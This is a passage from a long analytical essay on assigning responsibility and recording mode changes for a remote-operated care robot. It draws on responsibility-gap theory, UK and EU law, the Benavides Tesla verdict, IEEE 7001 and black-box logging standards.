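Participants also ranked the four versions for a series of household tasks, six of which the researchers analysed. For watering plants and collecting the mail, they preferred the two versions that work by themselves. For feeding a dog or playing board games with an ill mother, they most often wanted to steer the robot themselves. The two riskiest tasks were preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching the participant's own prescribed medicine after surgery. For both, participants overwhelmingly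 ranked the robot they steered themselves first, and the fully autonomous one came last.

This is thin evidence against the care robot's fetching mode. All 21 participants were between 18 and 34, 18 of them were women, and the researchers recruited them at an American university, the kind of sample Guideline 5 warns about. None of them used the robot. Some ranked the version they would have to steer lower because they doubted they could control it well, and someone whose hands shake would worry about this more. The researchers left variable autonomy for future work, so they did not ask how people feel when control shifts between person and robot during a task.

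The maker would have to put these questions to its own residents. Suppose one of them, who takes her evening dose in bed, says that no operator may look into her bedroom. The maker deletes the bedroom from the teleoperation row, and the robot waits at the door with the box. Requests to the operator fall from 383 a year to about 37, and failed handovers from 15 to 1.5. But the resident now gets out of bed and walks to the door every evening, so the assessor has to list a fall on that walk as a new hazard.

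## Assigning responsibility for each mode

If the resident falls on her evening walk to the bedroom door while the robot is in fetching mode and working as designed, her family will ask who is responsible. Fetching mode is at executive control on Beer and colleagues' scale, which means the robot senses, plans and acts by itself. That level doesn't establish whether the maker, the care service or the resident should have prevented the fall.

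A person who answers for an event usually meets three conditions that autonomy scales leave out: they knew what was happening or could have found out, they could do something about it, and they had a duty to act that they and others recognised. Somebody can easily meet one condition without the others. An operator who drives the robot into a walking frame outside the camera's view has control but not knowledge. The resident may see that a suitcase is blocking the hallway but be too frail to move it. Her daughter, who left it there, could move it in seconds, but nobody has told her that the robot needs a clear path.

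### Gaps, crumple zones and meaningful control

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that for some machines, nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so its maker can't predict what it will do and its operator may be unable to correct it. Blaming either of them for an accident then seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

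The care robot's software stays the same between updates, so its maker can test each version. The responsibility gap would open if the robot started learning its own shortcuts in each home. Even then, the maker would know that it was selling a robot it could not fully predict. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson replies to Matthias that a gap appears only if people choose to allow it, because they can decide in advance who will answer for a technology. Her argument is convincing for compensation, since a company can agree to pay for harm that nobody foresaw. It is less convincing for blame, because a maker that tested the robot carefully and warned of the remaining risk may owe the resident money without having done anything wrong.

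Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can wrongly blame an accident on someone who had little control over the automated system involved. That person, usually the nearest operator, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

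An experiment gives her some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes in cars that a person and software controlled together. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the person more than the machine.

However, the nearest person sometimes deserves blame. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, had a duty to watch the road and could have looked up. Elish's term doesn't help us determine how much of the blame was fairly hers. The three conditions are more helpful because Uber met them too. It knew that some operators broke its phone rules, and it could have kept a second person in the vehicle. If the outcome was unfair, it was because prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

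Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a standard for avoiding both problems in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their account has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. If the resident has good reason to keep strangers out of her bedroom at night, the robot should behave differently because of it.
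- **Tracing:** at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to be driving, but a person's presence is not enough to meet them. Methnani and colleagues point out that the person may have too little information to make a sensible decision, or may control one part of the system but not the part that matters.

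Tracking is hard to apply when people have conflicting reasons. The resident wants privacy, her daughter wants someone to look in every night, and her doctor wants the dose given on the hour. A robot that responds to one of them may fail the others, and the theory does not rank them. Tracing is easier to satisfy formally, since a care service could have a junior operator sign a form accepting responsibility, but this would create a moral crumple zone. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2022) turns the theory into properties that engineers can check. One that would help correct this problem is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

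### Variable autonomy as a remedy or a risk

Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy can secure meaningful human control. For control to pass smoothly between a robot and a person, designers have to decide who may transfer control of what, to whom, when and why. Recording these decisions lets an investigator trace an event back to a person, which gives the robot "accountability by design". Whoever takes over also needs the right information at the right moment, so the designers must make the system transparent.

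Their worked example is Apple's credit card. Applicants complained that its algorithm gave men much higher limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. Apple's representatives could not explain the decisions because Goldman Sachs had supplied the system, and applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues argue that, with variable autonomy, a disputed decision would have passed to a named person who could inspect, explain and correct it.

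The case shows why it helps to have a named person with access to the system. It is weak evidence for variable autonomy, because a competent appeals desk might have done the same job, and nobody built or tested the alternative. The argument also has a gap, because designers should define everyone's role if they want variable autonomy to work well, but they can build it without doing so. The competitor's care robot can take control back from its operator, and its maker may never have decided who is responsible for what happens next.

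Reinmund and colleagues cite this proposal and say they "take the opposite direction". They ask how to design variable autonomy itself responsibly: where it is appropriate, whom it might harm, and who should be accountable if control changes unexpectedly.

The two groups agree on much of the practical work. Both want designers to involve the people the robot affects and investigators to be able to reconstruct what happened. Methnani and colleagues also accept that a person may not respond to a request, and that whoever receives control must be capable, available and authorised to use it.

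Methnani and colleagues disagree with Reinmund and colleagues about whether adding variable autonomy is an improvement in itself. If a resident needs only spoken reminders, Methnani and colleagues' reasoning implies that a robot an operator can take over gives people more control. Reinmund and colleagues would first ask whether she needs a robot that strangers can drive around her home. That question should come first, because each extra change of mode adds a moment when people may be unsure who is in charge. For a resident who does need her medicine fetched, Methnani and colleagues' list of roles is a good way to establish who is in charge.

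### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Lawmakers can prevent some disputes by specifying in advance who is responsible at each moment. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this for road vehicles in Great Britain. It doesn't apply to indoor robots, but its structure is close to a table that names the responsible party for each mode.

The Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, may authorise a vehicle if one of its features can drive it autonomously, safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. A vehicle drives autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so as to step in immediately. Uber's vehicle in Tempe would not have qualified because it needed an operator to watch the road. If a vehicle has several such features, the authorisation must make it possible to tell which one is on at any moment.

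Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an authorised self-driving entity, a named company or individual listed on a public register. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving standard. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The minister may suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's agreement if the vehicle commits even a single traffic infraction.

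The **user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it while the feature drives. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the UK government's call for evidence on implementing the Act, the user-in-charge must stay awake, sober and in the driving seat, with a valid licence. They do not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but using a mobile phone is still illegal.

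When the vehicle needs to hand over control, it issues a transition demand, which tells the user-in-charge to take over by the end of a set period. Regulations must aim to ensure that the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, even if disabled, and has enough time to respond. The vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope safely if the person never takes over. The Act sets no minimum period, but a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets one of 10 seconds, which the UK government calls a de facto international benchmark.

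A car on a motorway cannot safely stop suddenly whenever it needs help, so it makes sense for it to keep driving during the transition. The care robot can stop before requesting help.

**Immunity.** The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. The protection depends on the timing:

| Moment | Does the person answer in criminal law for the driving? |
|---|---|
| Self-driving feature off | Yes, as the driver |
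| Feature on, no transition demand | No |
| Transition period running | No, until the person takes control |
| Person has taken control in time | Yes, except for an offence that results from what the vehicle did earlier and that careful, competent driving would not have avoided |
| Period over, person has not taken control | Yes, unless the offence results from the vehicle failing to deal safely with the missed handover |

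UK Parliament also excluded from the immunity unpaid tolls, offences over where a vehicle stands after the user-in-charge has chosen to leave it, and tampering with the equipment to use the feature where it is not authorised. A drunk user-in-charge still breaks the law, because the immunity covers only the manner of driving. Anyone claiming the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not expired. Proving this could be difficult without a reliable record of when control changed.

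If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. The UK government expects remote assistants to give advice that is not critical to safety, leaving the vehicle's software with "final responsibility" for how the vehicle drives. "Responsibility" here can only mean control, since software cannot pay a fine or explain itself to a court, so the authorised entity has to be accountable for the software's driving.

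Victims can be compensated before the companies involved resolve disputes about the software. Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A care service could arrange similar insurance for falls and missed doses.

The Act protects a person from becoming a moral crumple zone while the vehicle is driving, because they are not legally responsible for failing to watch a road they were allowed to ignore. The protection weakens once the transition period ends, when someone who is still confused becomes responsible anyway, so it depends heavily on how long that period is. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on the safety principles for judging these vehicles, excludes the handover back to the user-in-charge from its draft principles.

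Most of this framework is not yet in use. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the permit scheme for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, sellers may not describe a vehicle as "autonomous" or "self-driving" in marketing to UK users unless the government has authorised it or listed it under the 2018 law. But the minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the new Act until Parliament approves the safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government would present them in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports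 that a consultation on the rest of the framework should open around the turn of the year.

Nobody in Britain can therefore claim the user-in-charge's immunity yet. London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that Europe has no fully autonomous passenger service. Since 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve have offered rides in London with a safety driver behind the wheel. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) says the insurer's automatic liability probably does not apply to these rides, because a person has to supervise the vehicle. For now, London's safety drivers seem to be in much the same legal position as Vasquez was.

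### The Benavides verdict

Where no law has assigned the roles, a jury may have to divide responsibility after an accident. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while bending down to look for his phone. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

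In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla would have to pay a very large sum despite its minority share of responsibility, and 82 per cent of that sum is meant as punishment.

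The victims' side argued that the car lacked three things. Each has a counterpart in the care robot's specification:

| Missing from the car, according to the plaintiffs | Counterpart for the care robot |
|---|---|
| Software that blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Operating conditions: the rooms where each mode may run |
| A camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention | Evidence that the operator can take over |
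| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | Braking when a person misses something |

Autopilot is a Level 2 feature under SAE's definitions, so McGee had to watch the road. The jury accepted this but still held Tesla partly responsible for the mode's design.

Business groups argue against the verdict in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by the technical knowledge available when it was made. They also warn that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. This warning is reasonable, since Uber gave a similar reason for delaying its braking. It is a weaker answer to the other two complaints, because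 blocking Autopilot on an unsuitable road would not make the car brake for something that isn't there.

Tesla soon asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishment makes no sense when the driver was mainly at fault. The attorneys general of the three states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That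 would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a case page last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

The Florida verdict should worry a care robot maker whose only plan for assigning responsibility is to write "the operator is responsible at all times" in the manual. However, it is a single verdict under appeal, so it is not settled law, even in Florida.

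### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the duty of oversight between the "provider", which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it in the course of its work. For the care robot, the maker is the provider and the care service is the deployer. The resident is neither, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer.

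Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and bring it to a safe stop. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A care service that asked one operator to watch fifty homes would struggle to show that she had enough support. These forward-looking duties don't settle who compensates a resident for a missed dose.

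They also don't apply to every robot. A robot's AI is high-risk mainly when it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover and require an outside body to assess. The 2024 text lists the laws on machinery and medical devices. Software that learned to recognise people and triggers the care robot's brakes could therefore count as high-risk. A reminder that plays at a set time probably isn't AI under the Act, because it only follows a rule that a person wrote.

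*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, which would include most robots, and falls about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. The amending law also changed other provisions, so a maker should check the current text before assuming that the Act treats its robot as high-risk machinery.

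### A responsibility table for the care robot

The maker and the care service can assign duties themselves before the robot enters a home. The table below lists only duties that each person knows about and can carry out. Writing these duties into contracts, training and instructions makes them recognised. Local law, especially on who may handle medicines, could add more duties.

| Mode or change | Maker | Care service | Remote operator | Resident |
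|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Clock is right; alert goes out after 10 minutes without a response | Dose times match the prescription; someone phones or visits after an alert | No duty | Decides whether to take the medicine, if she is able to |
| Fetching | Robot brakes for people and stops when stuck | Right medicine is in the box | Answers requests; no duty to spot dangers the robot misses | May stop the robot; no duty to watch it |
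| Handover from robot to operator | Robot stays still, or continues braking for obstacles, until the operator's first command takes effect | Enough operators are free to answer | Driving, from her first command onwards | No duty |
| Teleoperation | Robot brakes for obstacles and stops if the picture is late | Operators have training and drive one robot at a time | Route, speed and keeping clear of people | May stop the robot |
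| Handover from operator to robot | Robot confirms that its obstacle detection works before it takes control | Operators know that they must wait for the confirmation | Driving, until the robot confirms | No duty |
| Stopped | Light, message and request for help all work | A care worker sets out after 30 minutes | Checks the picture before restarting | No duty to fetch the box herself |

The operator's duty during fetching is deliberately narrow because she has ten screens to cover and would probably miss the robot heading for the resident's foot. Making her responsible for spotting it would make her a moral crumple zone, blamed for an accident she had little chance of preventing.

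Under the handover rule, whoever has control keeps it until the other side has taken it. Under the UK Act, by contrast, the user-in-charge becomes answerable when the transition period ends, even if they have done nothing. A deadline is defensible for someone in the driving seat whose only job is to be ready to take over. The care robot's operator may be steering another robot when the request arrives, so the care service should remain responsible for an unanswered request until she gives a command.

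In the reminding mode, the resident has a choice but few duties. She can refuse her medicine, and if she understands what she is refusing, nobody has failed in their duty. If she has dementia, she may not be able to make that decision, so the care service needs a different entry for her.

### One missed dose

Suppose the evening dose is due at 8 p.m. The robot plays its reminder, and at 8.02 the resident asks for the box. A suitcase is blocking the hallway, so by 8.03 the robot has stopped, switched on its light and asked the operator for help, but nobody answers. A care worker sets out at 8.33 and arrives at 8.58. The doctor's written opinion covers a delay of up to 45 minutes, so the care worker does not give the medicine, and the resident misses her dose.

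The robot was fetching at executive control until it stopped. Who answers for the unanswered request depends on facts that the level leaves out:

| What the investigator finds | Who mainly answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was helping other residents the whole time | Care service | She could not act, and the service had decided how many homes she covered |
| The operator had left her desk without telling anyone | Operator, and the care service if it had no backup | She had the duty and could have carried it out |
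| A software update had stopped requests from reaching her | Maker | She could not have known that the robot needed help |

Each of them might have to explain the failure to different people. Methnani and colleagues distinguish legal, professional, political, administrative and social accountability. A court might want to know whether the care service was negligent, an inspector might ask how many other residents missed a dose that week, and the family would probably want to know why nobody phoned.

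None of the three findings explains why the backup failed. The robot stopped at 8.03 and the medicine had to arrive by 8.45. After the 30-minute wait, the care worker had 12 minutes for a 25-minute journey, so she would have been late whatever the operator was doing. The maker had chosen the 30-minute wait, the care service knew how far away its staff were, and the doctor had set the deadline, but nobody was responsible for comparing the three numbers. This is also a responsibility gap, although machine learning did not cause it.

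The table also has no column for the daughter, whose suitcase started the trouble. Blaming her would be unfair, because nobody had told her about the robot. The care service should take on two more duties: telling regular visitors to keep the hallway clear, and checking the time limit against the prescription and the travel time for each home. With a limit of 15 minutes, the care worker would have set out at 8.18 and arrived at 8.43, two minutes before the deadline.

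## Telling people which mode the robot is in, and recording it

In the case of the missed dose, responsibility depended on whether a request for help had reached the operator's screen and what she was doing when it arrived. Without a record, an investigator could only ask the people involved, some of whom would have reason to protect themselves. The resident's need for information was more urgent that evening, because she could see the robot standing in the hallway with its light on but didn't know whether anyone was coming.

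### What operators, bystanders and investigators need

The operator needs to know which mode the robot is in and which change is coming next. For example, when a resident takes her evening dose in bed, the robot stops at the bedroom door and the operator has to drive it in. If the operator's screen shows this stop while the robot is still 4 m away, the operator has the 8 seconds needed to be ready when it arrives. The operator might also see that three robots will reach three bedrooms in the same minute, and ask a colleague to take one. If the screen showed only the current mode, the operator would get all three requests at once, without warning.

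The operator also needs to know which safeguards are working. In Tempe, even an attentive operator wouldn't have known that the car had detected an emergency and was holding back its braking.

Residents and visitors need to know whether a person is driving the robot and whether a person is watching through it. The robot's mode indicates only whether a person is driving.

| Situation | Who drives | Who sees the camera picture | Signal |
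|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching, with the operator busy elsewhere | Robot | Nobody | Driving light shows "robot" |
| Fetching, while the operator looks at the picture | Robot | Operator | Driving light shows "robot"; camera light on |
| Stopped, while the operator checks the picture | Nobody | Operator | Camera light on |
| Teleoperation | Operator | Operator | Driving light shows "person"; camera light on; spoken message beforehand |

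The first two rows are the same mode, so a light that showed only the mode would not tell a resident whether a stranger could see her. The maker should wire the camera light to the video connection, so that it comes on whenever video leaves the house. If the light followed the mode instead, it would stay off when a software bug opened the connection during fetching.

No single signal reaches everybody. A resident who has taken out her hearing aids will miss the spoken message, and a visitor won't know what a blue light means unless there are words next to it.

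Investigators come later and have time to study technical detail. They need exact times and the order of events, including events that nobody in the house noticed.

### Grading transparency with IEEE 7001

An early Robohub post, *the infrastructure of life part 2 transparency*, points out that an elderly relative doesn't need to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it does. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, builds on this idea. According to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it sets five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) dates its publication to 4 March 2022 and notes that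 it is free to read and covers care robots.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that led to the standard. It defines transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a person. The information has to be honest, bear on the causes of what the system did, and come in a form that means something to that person. Each level is a feature that an assessor can find to be present or absent. These are the draft's scales for two of the groups, in shortened form:

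| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | The robot answers "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a published standard and includes high-level decisions |
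| 4 | The robot answers "what would you do if…?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels don't build on each other, so a maker can choose the ones that suit the product. The care robot's resident would probably get more from levels 1, 3 and 4 than from an interactive manual. If she asked why the robot had stopped, it could answer that something was blocking the hallway and that it had asked the operator for help.

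One question Winfield and colleagues suggest for level 4 is what the robot would do if the user fell down. An accurate answer from the care robot would be that it might not notice, but would alert the care service after 10 minutes if she didn't respond to her next reminder. A family that heard this before buying the robot would know not to rely on it as a fall alarm.

The care robot needs level 4 for investigators. Winfield and colleagues choose level 3 for an invented hospital cleaning robot because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The care robot also has few behaviours, but responsibility for an accident can depend on why it changed mode.

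The scale for the public fits a robot with a remote operator less well. Level 1 requires that people be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and that the system identify itself at the start of an interaction. These requirements prevent a machine from passing as a person. But in the care robot's teleoperation mode, the resident may mistake a person for a machine. The robot could meet the requirements by introducing itself as a robot when it sets off, yet still mislead her by passing control to the operator at the bedroom door.

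Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a care robot with a printed manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and ask makers to give a level for each group. Assessors should be as wary of "complies with IEEE 7001" on a brochure as they would be of "Level 4".

Higher levels also have a drawback. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. An operator who reads a fluent explanation of why the robot stopped may look less carefully at the picture before restarting it.

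### Transparency in variable autonomy research

Neither of the two scales above mentions a change of mode, and researchers who build robots with variable autonomy have mostly neglected the subject too. A 2024 survey by Methnani and others found that their papers mostly overlook transparency and explainability, or do not consider them explicitly. Some of the robots may still have had good displays that the papers never discussed.

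The survey proposes breaking the problem down by the mission of the human-robot team, who the stakeholder is, what needs explaining, why that person needs it, and how to provide it. Here are the answers for the evening handover at the bedroom door, where the mission is to get the medicine to a resident in bed:

| Who | What | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The robot will stop at the door, as planned | To be ready to drive | Notice on her screen when the robot is 4 m away |
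| Resident | A person is about to drive in and will see her | To cover herself or refuse | Spoken message and light before the camera passes the door |
| Investigator | Who took control, when and why | To establish whose duties applied | Log entry |

The resident's message has the strictest deadline. If it plays once the robot is in the room, she has lost the chance to refuse.

### Tesla's product names in California

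Buyers see a product's name before they see any manual or light. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". But the features needed an alert driver throughout. Autopilot matches the speed of traffic and helps steer within a lane, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*.

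The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* gives the fullest account of what followed. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name.

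On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its dealer licence, having already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Press reports differ on the details. The Associated Press's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times's *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026) give the deadline as 90 days and describe the ruling as covering both names.

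A regulator can challenge an advertisement on behalf of everyone who might read it, but buyers have a harder time suing over one as a group. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because there was no proof that all the members had seen the same statement.

The DMV's order changed Tesla's marketing, but the case does not show that drivers now watch the road more. The word "Supervised" at least indicates that drivers have a duty, but it does not explain what supervising involves, and it appears beside "full self-driving", which suggests that they have little to do. Autopilot was also in use in the Benavides crash, where the driver was looking for his phone.

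The care robot's maker could avoid this problem by showing a proposed name to 20 people who take medicine every day and asking what they think a person still has to do. If most of them believe that a robot called "AutoNurse" would notice a wrong tablet in the box, the maker needs another name, even if the manual is accurate.

### Home robots with remote operators

Some makers of home robots now include a remote human operator as part of the product. The American company 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid robot that costs $20,000, or $499 a month, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports. NEO is meant to work by itself by default, but the first robots delivered will do only basic tasks on their own.

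For anything harder, the owner can book a session in what 1X calls Expert Mode. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot, describes how 1X says the mode works:

1. The owner schedules the session. The expert, a 1X employee in the United States, cannot connect at will.
2. The owner admits the expert by voice or phone.
3. Rings of light in place of the robot's ears change colour for as long as the expert is connected.
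4. The expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and moves the robot while wearing a virtual reality headset.
5. Software blurs people in the picture, and the robot stays out of any area the owner has marked as off limits.

This is more open than Tesla was in October 2024, when its Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event. Remote operators controlled part of what the robots did, and Elon Musk didn't mention it on stage. The steps above also answer most of the questions in the care robot's mode table, including who can start the change and how the household knows.

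They are promises by the company, though, and they leave some people out. The owner has consented to the session, but a visiting friend has not, and may not know what the coloured rings mean. Blurring faces does not hide letters on the table, as SMARTmania points out, and BGR adds that the operator can also hear through the robot. Owners can also drive NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, using a phone app and a headset. A son who checked on his mother this way would be as invisible to her as a stranger, so the rings should change colour for him too.

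The off-limits areas apply in every mode, so a family that marks the bathroom to keep the expert out also stops NEO from cleaning it unaided. Separate limits for each mode would let the robot enter the bathroom alone while keeping the expert out. The care robot's mode table has the opposite arrangement for the bedroom, which is open to the operator but closed to the robot by itself. A maker with only one list of rooms can offer neither arrangement.

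A light on NEO's head shows who is watching now, but a household also needs to know who may watch the recordings later. 1X uses each expert session to train the robot's software, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 supply data from their homes. 1X says that sharing is optional and that the robot works without it.

### The ethical black box

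A recording can also help the people in the home. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", equivalent to an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the box "ethical" because they think using a social robot without one would be irresponsible.

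The box stores three types of record. The first gives the robot's name and maker and the contact details of the person responsible for it. The second gives the number of stored entries and their dates. The third, which makes up nearly all the data, describes what the robot sensed, decided and did. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. This one-way flow conflicts with another suggested use of the box, helping the robot answer "why did you just do that?", because the robot would have to read its own records. The conflict is acknowledged in a footnote.

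By default, the box records wheel movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, a camera picture about every 10 seconds, and commands when somebody gives them. At 0.5 m/s, the care robot travels 1 m between sensor readings and 5 m between pictures, which is most of the way to the medicine box. An operator could take over, drive the robot into a walking frame and hand back control between two pictures. The box therefore needs to record each mode change as a separate entry when it happens.

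The draft has no field for this. It has fields for text commands and for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, so an override might appear as the word "Halt", with no record of who gave the command. In a home with a resident and a remote operator, that is often what the investigator most needs to know. Apart from housekeeping items such as the time and a checksum, every field about the robot's operation is optional, so a maker could follow the draft and record almost nothing.

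It does allow up to 99 extra manufacturer-defined fields, so the care robot's maker could add the mode. The maker should keep those entries in a separate store, because the box overwrites its oldest records when it is full. Continuous recording at the default rates produces about 52,000 records a day, so a box with room for a million would fill in under three weeks. If a family complained a month after a missed dose, the box would already have overwritten that day's records.

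The draft's sample log shows how a small error could mislead. A "Run" command sits between entries from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, but its timestamp is 08:40:27.1, the same as the earlier "Halt" command's. This is presumably a copying mistake, but in a real log it could lead a reader to think that two people had given opposite commands at the same instant.

### What cars have to record

Rules for cars distinguish two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder captures the physical side of a crash, such as the change in speed and whether the anti-lock brakes were active. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the automated system and the driver were doing. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, says its purpose is to establish the cause of any crash and identify the status of the system and the driver. The difference matters because, as the IEEE Standards Association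 notes, investigators of driverless car accidents have had simple event recorders that showed what went wrong but not why.

Under UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, a car must record the time and reason whenever the system switches on or off or requires the driver to take over. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that a log of transfers of control between system and driver helps to show who had operational responsibility at the time of an incident. A record of the system's fallback manoeuvres also lets investigators check whether the system responded correctly.

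The rules for more capable vehicles are newer. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum endorsed a guidance document in June 2025. It adds that the expert group then moved the guidance into annexes of the planned UN regulation on automated driving systems and expected to settle two remaining items before meetings in June 2026. At the same session, Sweden's representative asked about aligning the older rules in Regulation 157 with the new ones. Unless they are aligned, two automated cars in the same collision could keep different records.

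How to record a change of mode is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 160* lists a paper from May 2026 on driving mode transitions and collision investigation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN's working party on automated vehicles has agreed that people may use DSSAD data to settle liability, but that this is not its main purpose. The record may therefore lack evidence needed only to decide liability, such as proof that the driver noticed the demand.

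None of these rules applies to the care robot, but they are a good model for its log.

### One log entry

An entry for a change of mode needs seven fields: the time, the old mode, the new mode, who or what initiated the change, the trigger, the alert and the acknowledgement. This is the entry for the evening when the suitcase blocked the hallway:

| Field | Entry | Question about blame |
|---|---|---|
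| Time | 20:03:00 | Could anyone still have delivered the dose by 20:45? |
| Old mode | Fetching | Whose duties applied before the change? |
| New mode | Stopped | Whose duties applied after it? |
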